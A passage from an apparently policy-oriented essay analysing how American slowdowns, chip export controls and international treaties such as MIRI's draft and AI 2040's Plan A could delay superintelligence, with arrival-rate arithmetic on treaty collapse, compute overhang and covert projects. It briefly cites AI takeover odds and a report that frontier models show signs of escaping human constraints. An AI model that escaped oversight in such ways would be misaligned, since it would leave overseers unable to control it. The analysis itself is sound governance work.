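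These two positions are hard to reconcile with a lead of four to eight months. A year fits if China would take that long to catch up, but two years would need a larger lead than the United States appears to have. This helps explain why Amodei combines a slowdown at home with measures to hold China back. Anthropic has described a scenario for 2028 in which the United States closes the gaps in its export controls, acts against distillation and leads by 12 to 24 months (Tokenfeed, *Anthropic warns Washington win the AI race or lose the ending*), almost exactly as long as the slowdown Amodei wants.

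The AI Futures Project thinks a year or two of slowdown is far too little. Lifland argues, in a reply to Amodei's second essay, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any plausible American lead, so it would probably require international coordination. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that domestic measures could be enough, but acknowledges that Amodei never quite says so. Amodei does include coordination with China as the third step of his plan, alongside continued export controls.

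The two sides differ only modestly about China. They disagree mainly about how long it takes to learn to build superintelligence safely. Someone who thinks 18 months of careful work would be enough can reasonably hope that the United States could finish it before China catches up, which would not be a reasonable hope for someone who thinks it takes ten years.

Amodei and Lifland also disagree about the order of events. Amodei rejects a pause, whereas Lifland wants one as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China refused a deal and kept racing, the United States would resume development, but no faster than it had to. The risk is that China might treat an American pause as a gift and feel less need to negotiate.

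Even without a deal, the group considers a domestic slowdown well worthwhile. In an example with made-up figures, a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover, and American regulation lowers this to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The United States could tighten its limits if China adopted similar ones and loosen them if China sped up.

Some people think any slowdown would give China the lead, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Leavy thinks a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by providing the free, downloadable models that everybody else builds on. China already leads in downloadable models, with three billion downloads of its Qwen model in six months. Leavy fears that required tests and inspections would stop American companies from competing.

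The point about downloads may be right, but it concerns market share and has little to do with who builds superintelligence first. The conclusion about superintelligence follows only if the slowdown lasts longer than the US lead. A 14-day wait can't use up a four-month lead, but a three-year halt almost certainly would, unless China also slowed.

Leavy's view is more persuasive as a worry about whether the United States could end a slowdown in time. The government would have to notice that China had nearly caught up, which is difficult if Chinese companies keep their best models secret. It would then have to repeal or relax its rules within weeks, and research teams that had moved to other work would need time to start again. A cautious government would therefore use only part of its lead. If it thought China was a year behind and kept four months in reserve, the slowdown would gain eight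 months.

Bauschard questions whether "the lead" is clear enough to base a policy on. One country might have the better model for mathematics while the other has better robots and more AI in its factories. This vagueness matters less for forecasting superintelligence, because the formula uses only the date on which each country would build it.

### What China intends

All of this assumes that China would keep going. If it slowed down as well, nobody would be catching up. Suppose the United States is willing to slow by 24 months but will resume after 12 if China doesn't follow. With a 20% chance that China follows, the expected delay is a little over 14 months:

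0.20 × 24 + 0.80 × 12 = 14.4

Different guesses about China also account for much of the Swift Centre panel's disagreement about whether a one-year delay would last for two.

The Chinese government responded with hostility to Amodei's September essay. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The essay proposed a slowdown but also asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips to China, and the Chinese researchers interviewed by the state-run *Global Times* objected mainly to that combination. One of them, Xiang Ligang, complained that Amodei admits a slowdown will need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. This is an objection to the terms, so it leaves open how China would respond to a slowdown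 that applied equally to both countries.

Other statements that autumn expressed much more worry about AI itself. In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

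If *Astral Codex Ten* was right in 2025 that China's leaders didn't really believe in superintelligence, the *Qiushi* essay may mark a real change. But it is only an essay, and safety standards don't necessarily slow development. The United States also saw a series of alarmed statements in 2026, but it adopted no binding limit. The essay seems a good reason to raise the estimated chance that China would match an American slowdown, but not to treat it as likely.

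China's proposed export controls are even weaker evidence of restraint. In October the government proposed requiring approval to export 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology that is already public and doesn't cover foreigners' use of Chinese AI through websites and apps. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The rules would limit who else gets Chinese AI, but Chinese companies could still develop it as fast as before.

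Chinese researchers face the same pressure as American ones. Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek, expects AI to match his own specialist programming within a year. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) quotes a blog post in which Liu explains that if he slacked off, other companies' models would develop anyway and end his career just the same. He especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. This is the catch-up argument from the Chinese side, and it suggests that a slowdown by American companies would remove at least one of the reasons people like Liu give for continuing.

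### Chip export controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap in AI. Chinese developers appear to agree that the controls hurt. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says they talk about their limited compute "all the time".

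The effect of export controls depends on how well they are enforced. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by IFP of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add ten times as much, and if the United States also allowed sales of its better chips, its overall advantage would fall to about two to one. Patel points out that Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which makes part of the controls pointless. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants the government to act against both smuggling and remote access, and he supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

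Whether the controls bring superintelligence closer depends on what the United States does with its lead. A chip that an American manufacturer can't sell to China is one that an American company can buy. If the United States is ahead and doesn't slow down, the controls may therefore bring the world's date slightly forward. If it does slow down, they give the slowdown more time before China catches up. In an invented example, the controls move the American date from month 25 to month 24 and the Chinese date from month 29 to month 40:

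| | World arrival, no American slowdown | World arrival, 18-month American slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Without export controls | Month 25 | Month 29 |
| With export controls | Month 24 | Month 40 |

Export controls bring superintelligence a month closer in the column without a slowdown and delay it by 11 months in the column with one. A forecaster who assumes no slowdown could therefore conclude, correctly under that assumption, that export controls hardly matter.

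It would be surprising if the controls sped China up overall, because even an efficient developer can do more with more chips. Some people think the controls will backfire by pushing China to make its own chips and use them more efficiently. *Astral Codex Ten* answers that China was determined to make its own chips anyway, and that its researchers were already looking for efficiencies as hard as they could. In 2025 Chinese models were no more efficient than American ones, though Kimi K3 has weakened that point.

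The political effects are harder to dismiss. The commerce ministry's reaction to Amodei's essay suggests that the controls make China less willing to slow down alongside the United States, which could cost more time than they gain. In the earlier example, where China had a 20% chance of following, each ten-point fall in that chance shortens the expected delay by 1.2 months. Controls that added three months to China's catch-up time would still be worth having on those numbers, even if they removed all hope of cooperation:

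1.00 × 15 = 15

The balance tips the other way if cooperation could last much longer than two years, as the AI Futures Project hopes.

A very large American lead could also provoke China. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it succeeded. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a war there would probably delay superintelligence in both countries by more than any of the American rules under debate would.

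## Would an international agreement prevent superintelligence or only postpone it?

An international agreement would probably only postpone superintelligence. Under the two most developed proposals, restrictions are expected to end once development is safe. The length of the delay depends mostly on how long the agreement lasts and how quickly development could restart if it collapsed, and less on how strict the rules are.

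### Two proposals

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, have drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The upper limit is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, exceeded it about fourfold. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities, and the coalition would ban research that leads towards superintelligence.

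Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be "technically sufficient to forestall" superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately. They expect the halt could last decades, and they give no date for its end. But they acknowledge that the agreement might not last long enough and that advances in AI could weaken it.

One such advance may already have happened. The draft is meant to stop AI development before AI can automate AI research, because a model that can do so could find better algorithms without another large training run. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control what people do with existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would require more invasive inspections. METR's estimate that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests this stage has begun. If so, the 2025 draft would probably work less well if governments adopted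 it now than if they had adopted it in 2025.

*AI 2040*'s Plan A lets development continue slowly. In 2029 the United States and China agree to track AI chips and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can audit. They then gradually raise a shared limit on AI capability. In 2035 they pause, with AIs about as capable as top human experts, and use those AIs to work on safety. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

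The AI Futures Project recommends that governments adopt Plan A, without predicting that they will, and predicts what would follow if they did. Superintelligence arrives around 2040 in this scenario, so that date is a forecast conditional on governments adopting the plan.

The 2040 date assumes that governments sign the deal and that the United States then handles it well for a decade. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the United States makes only good choices in the story, while other countries act as the group would expect them to. A forecast that assumed only a signed deal would also have to include deals that fall apart, and many of its dates would be earlier.

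In the story, superintelligence comes soon after the AIs have proved trustworthy, but Alexander says this timing is mainly for the sake of the plot. If the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure superintelligence was safe, he thinks people should give them until 2100.

### Arrival rates

The arrival rate is the chance per year that somebody builds superintelligence, given that nobody has built it yet. When the rate changes over time, the probability by a given date T is:

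P(built by T) = 1 − exp(−sum of arrival rates up to T)

Here exp is the exponential function, and the sum counts each year's rate once. In an invented example, the rate is 0.25 a year without an agreement and 0.02 under one:

| What happens over ten years | Sum of rates | Chance of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 2.50 | 92% |
| The agreement holds throughout | 0.20 | 18% |
| It collapses after five years and the rate returns to 0.25 | 1.35 | 74% |
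| It collapses after five years and stored-up compute doubles the rate to 0.50 | 2.60 | 93% |

In the last row, the ten-year forecast is about the same as it would be without an agreement, although the world has had five fairly safe years.

Making the rules stricter helps little if the agreement collapses early. Even if the agreement cut the rate to zero but collapsed after five years, the chance of superintelligence within ten years would fall only from 74% to 71%. A looser agreement, with a rate of 0.06, would bring the chance down to 45% if it lasted all ten years. Negotiators should usually prefer a looser agreement that governments would keep to a stricter one that they would abandon.

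The formula also shows how hard permanent prevention would be. Even if the rate stayed at 0.02 forever, the chance that somebody builds superintelligence would reach 63% after 50 years and 86% after a century. The rate has to keep falling to leave a good chance that nobody ever builds it. If the rate halved every decade, the chance that somebody eventually builds it would level off at 33%.

### How long agreements last

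Alexander thinks the greatest danger of going too slowly is that the deal falls apart. He points out that the START and New START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

Past arms control agreements give a very rough base rate for how often such agreements end. The Washington Naval Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the two START treaties (counted as one) and the Iran deal were in force for a combined total of about 76 years, and all of them have ended. That is about one ending every 19 years, or 5% a year. But this rate is biased upward because it counts only agreements that ended. Including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, which are both over 50 years old and still in force, lowers it to about 2% a year.

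This table applies those rates to the invented example, with the agreement at risk of collapse at the end of each year:

| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of superintelligence within ten years if the rate returns to 0.25 | The same if the rate jumps to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 18% |
| 2% | 27% | 29% |
| 5% | 38% | 44% |

Even the highest figure is less than half of the 92% forecast without an agreement, so a temporary agreement can still change a ten-year forecast a great deal.

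A treaty can also stay in force without working, as when the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme while it belonged to the convention banning such weapons. Across 82 of the better studies of treaties' effects, only agreements on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended. In other fields, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to make treaties more effective. That is mildly encouraging for the two AI proposals, which both rely heavily on inspection and enforcement, but it gives no success rate for a ban on a technology.

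Scharre and Lamberth (2022) looked at past attempts at arms control and concluded that success depends on whether a ban is desirable and whether it is feasible. A ban's desirability depends on the weapon's military value weighed against how horrible people think it is. Superintelligence would be extreme on both counts, since it might win any war or kill everybody. Governments that think mostly about the military advantage will be tempted to cheat, while those that think mostly about the danger will have a strong reason to comply. So an agreement could become fragile if a new president doubted the danger.

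Growth in compute also makes an agreement fragile. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), two countries pause their AI research but keep adding chips. The country that is behind would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it secretly resumed research at the start of the pause, but less than six months if it resumed two years later. Its rival therefore has less and less time to react, and both must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

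In Gan's example, the agreement lasts 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement lasts 25.5 months if both countries also commit to verified safety research.

Plan A's pause lasts five years, which looks far too long by these figures. But Gan assumes that compute quadruples every year. In Plan A it grows by only about 25% to 100% a year from 2034, so the time to react would shrink more slowly. However, Plan A also lets China and others catch up with the United States, and Gan finds that countries at the same level have less time to react to a breakout. Gan's general point that a pause gets harder to keep as chips accumulate seems sound, but the exact number of months depends on assumed payoffs and deserves little weight.

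Agreements also rarely define success. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined eight arms and environmental agreements and found that none had specific criteria for ending once its goal was achieved. They mainly cover what happens if a country wants to leave early. Even a treaty with no end date can end if all its members agree, and a country might try to justify leaving by claiming that circumstances had fundamentally changed, for example because a non-member was about to overtake everyone.

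Finke recommends a fixed period of limits, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the quickest construction of a large AI data centre so far. With a fixed end date, however, companies that expected the limits to expire could spend the final years preparing to go as fast as possible.

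### What builds up during a pause

One worry about a slowdown is compute overhang, the computing power that accumulates unused while it lasts. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple models of what happens when a pause ends. In the first, progress resumes at its old rate, so a five-year pause delays superintelligence by five years. In the second, developers quickly catch up to where they would have been, so superintelligence that would have arrived during the pause arrives soon after it ends. The actual outcome would probably fall somewhere between the two.

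There is little historical support for the second model. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for precedents and found none. Commenters on the post discussed two partial exceptions, land speed records and the US Navy between the world wars, but neither changed the conclusion much.

AI could be different because its main input, chips, has other uses. With most technologies, people stop investing when they stop development. AI companies might keep buying chips throughout a pause to serve their customers, and could move those chips to research within days of its end. An agreement that forbids new models but lets the industry grow is therefore more prone to overhang than one that shrinks the industry.

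In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects to Plan A's deliberate addition of chips. In the scenario, the world's stock of compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. From this, Davidson calculates that an explosion would go 25 times as fast if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it broke down in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

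Larsen (2026) gives a slightly different estimate in *Plan A*, a follow-up post on open questions. Ten times less compute would make the explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship held for a 10,000-fold increase in compute, that interval would correspond to an explosion about 150 to 4,100 times as fast. Nobody has experience with increases this large, so the figures show little more than that the explosion would be extremely fast.

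Whether superintelligence comes one day or two weeks after the agreement breaks down hardly affects a forecast of the date, but the speed matters more because it makes a breakdown more likely. A country that could secretly build superintelligence within a week would be strongly tempted to try, and its rival would have a reason to try first. Plan A adds to the problem by requiring companies to publish new algorithms even when the consortium then forbids their use, so a country that broke the agreement could start using them at once.

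To guard against a deal collapsing, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. If the deal failed, each country could destroy the other's chips. The chips would also stop working unless the other side kept authorising them. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the aim as making progress reversible by destroying compute added since the deal. If this worked, the arrival rate after a collapse might be lower than before the agreement. In the ten-year example, a rate of 0.10 after the fifth year would give a 45% chance of superintelligence, compared with 74% if the rate returned to 0.25 and 93% if it rose to 0.50.

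Davidson doubts that it would work. The victim would have to detect cheating and destroy the data centres within days, perhaps while the cheater was defending them. Davidson worries most about whether the victim would be willing to act. If the United States cheated and China retaliated, China would expect to lose its own data centres too. To prevent a quick recovery, the two countries would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. The American project might also have copied its models somewhere safe. Fear of retaliation makes nuclear deterrence work, but here it could stop China from punishing the United States at all.

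This objection seems strong because a threat to wreck one's own economy is believable only while leaders remain convinced that the alternative could kill everyone, and Plan A needs several successive governments to share that conviction.

Davidson suggests freezing the supply of chips and letting capability rise slowly through better algorithms. The world could still add chips later if that turned out to be safer, whereas destroying data centres would be very difficult. Larsen agrees that a plan based mainly on limiting compute would be easier to enforce. The main argument for adding chips is that they allow large models whose reasoning people can read. Better algorithms might produce smaller models whose reasoning nobody can follow, and the algorithms might leak to secret projects. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* also defends adding compute, provided that governments prepare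 for a breakdown. Davidson leans towards starting with the freeze but isn't sure which approach is safer. The freeze looks better for anyone concerned mainly with how long the delay lasts.

### Superintelligence on modest hardware

Controls on chips work because the most advanced AI needs thousands of them. That may change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run at their limit of 10^24 operations would achieve in five years what takes about 240 times as much today:

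3^5 × 10^24 ≈ 2.4 × 10^26

That is larger than the training runs the Biden administration wanted companies to report. If the trend continued long enough, consumer computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues think monitoring them might be impossible and would certainly be wrong.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven when it appeared, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need far less still, and governments might get little warning of it.

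Such progress makes the arrival rate rise over time, so an agreement that looks very effective in its first decade could be nearly useless by the end of its second. If the rate began at 0.02 a year and grew by 20% a year, the chance of superintelligence would be about 40% after ten years and 98% after twenty, compared with 33% after twenty years at a steady rate of 0.02.

Some evidence suggests that the threat is smaller than the threefold trend implies. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that some improvements depend on scale, so rapid progress in software may be hard without more training compute. People with a small cluster would then gain much less from new algorithms than a large company would. However, Epoch AI calls the evidence shaky, and automated researchers might find ways around the limit.

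The trend also reflects years in which large companies spent heavily on research. An agreement that stopped most of this spending would slow the trend, and the MIRI draft goes further by banning the research itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. But a research ban is hard to define and enforce, and it would need to cover the AI systems that now do some of the research.

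Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach. It makes research public and tries to ensure that most improvement comes from larger training runs. Companies have less reason to look for a breakthrough if they must share it with competitors, but a breakthrough that works on modest hardware would become available to everybody. Alexander thinks a deal between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible once a dangerous AI fits on academic-grade hardware. He wants the agreement to achieve its purpose well before then, within a few decades at most.

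### Covert projects

A government might also sign the agreement and still run a secret project. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate about 98.5% of existing chips. A project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

If a project with full compute needed another year, Larsen's estimate about compute implies that one with 1.5% as much would need about 26 years, or between 10 and 44 across Larsen's interval. This calculation is rough because it extrapolates well beyond the tenfold reduction the estimate describes, and it ignores published algorithms, which would shorten the time. A figure somewhat above ten years is therefore believable, though Larsen says that members of the team had different intuitions and remain quite uncertain.

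If the estimate is right, covert projects barely affect a five-year forecast under an agreement, but they could account for most of the probability of superintelligence in a twenty-year forecast. This is another reason to expect the arrival rate to rise over time.

Countries outside the agreement may matter sooner. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably reach today's AI frontier in a couple of years, though superintelligence might take it much longer. But they expect the two powers to be able to bring in or restrain almost every other country.

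Suspicion could damage an agreement as much as an actual secret project could. A government that wrongly believed its rival was secretly close to superintelligence might decide it was safer to leave. Good inspections therefore help both by finding hidden chips and by reassuring governments when there are none.

### Could a pause end the boom?

The concerns so far all suggest that an agreement would delay superintelligence for less time than its supporters hope, but one LessWrong user fears that the delay would be longer. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress has only two basic drivers, the long-run improvement of chips known as Moore's law and the recent surge of investment. Investment depends on momentum and market sentiment, and would be hard to restart once it stopped. A pause would therefore probably cause an "AI winter", a long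 period of little funding, with only Moore's law driving progress.

If this is right, the arrival rate wouldn't return to 0.25 when an agreement ended. If it rose only to 0.05 in the example of a collapse after five years, the ten-year chance of superintelligence would be 30%, compared with 74% if the rate recovered fully and 93% with an overhang. At that rate, a short agreement could delay superintelligence by decades.

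In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) sees little risk that a halt would last for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about AI if it is as useful as its supporters believe. Grace compares the fear of such a long halt to that of a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again.

Each argument is plausible over a different period. Investors who had lost money to one ban would probably demand a high return before they risked another, so spending could stay low for years. It seems much less likely to stay low for generations, because companies and governments would already know that AI worked. The AI winters of the 1970s and late 1980s followed disappointing results, whereas this slowdown would follow a political decision that politicians could reverse.

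The type of agreement also matters. Under Plan A, companies would keep selling better AI for several years and add huge amounts of compute, so the boom would largely continue. The MIRI agreement would stop the development of more capable general models but allow people to use existing ones. That would remove one of the main reasons to build new data centres and make an AI winter far more plausible.

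The winter and the overhang are unlikely to occur together, because if investment collapses, there will be fewer new chips to redirect when the agreement ends, and many of the old ones will have worn out or become obsolete. A forecaster who fears both should give each a probability and take the weighted average of the results. With even odds, the 30% and 93% average to about 62%, which is lower than the 74% for a simple return to the old rate. The average combines two very different futures, but because it is below 74%, the possibility of an overhang isn't automatically a reason to expect agreements to fail.

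### Would permanent prevention be a loss?

wolajacy offers the winter as an argument against pausing, because on this view never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk. Somebody who thinks nobody should ever build it would find the same prediction encouraging.

Finke notes that most proposals to limit AI would eventually lift the limits, because broad restrictions would give up the benefits of AI along with the risks. Some people want a permanent ban on certain levels of capability. The MIRI draft would lift its restrictions after conditions are met such as a long record of successful safety research and a scientific consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work.

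Alexander also thinks a delay could last too long. More time for safety research lowers the risk from AI, but each extra year adds to the chance of a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or some other disaster that superintelligence might have prevented. He expects further delay to start doing more harm than good in decades, not centuries.

These people therefore care about different probabilities. Supporters of a permanent ban want to reduce the chance that anybody ever builds superintelligence. MIRI and the AI Futures Project want to reduce the chance that somebody builds it before it is safe, and would count a safe arrival in 2040 or 2060 as a success. wolajacy wants it to remain likely that somebody eventually builds it, and so might have less reason to oppose a short delay that left the boom intact.
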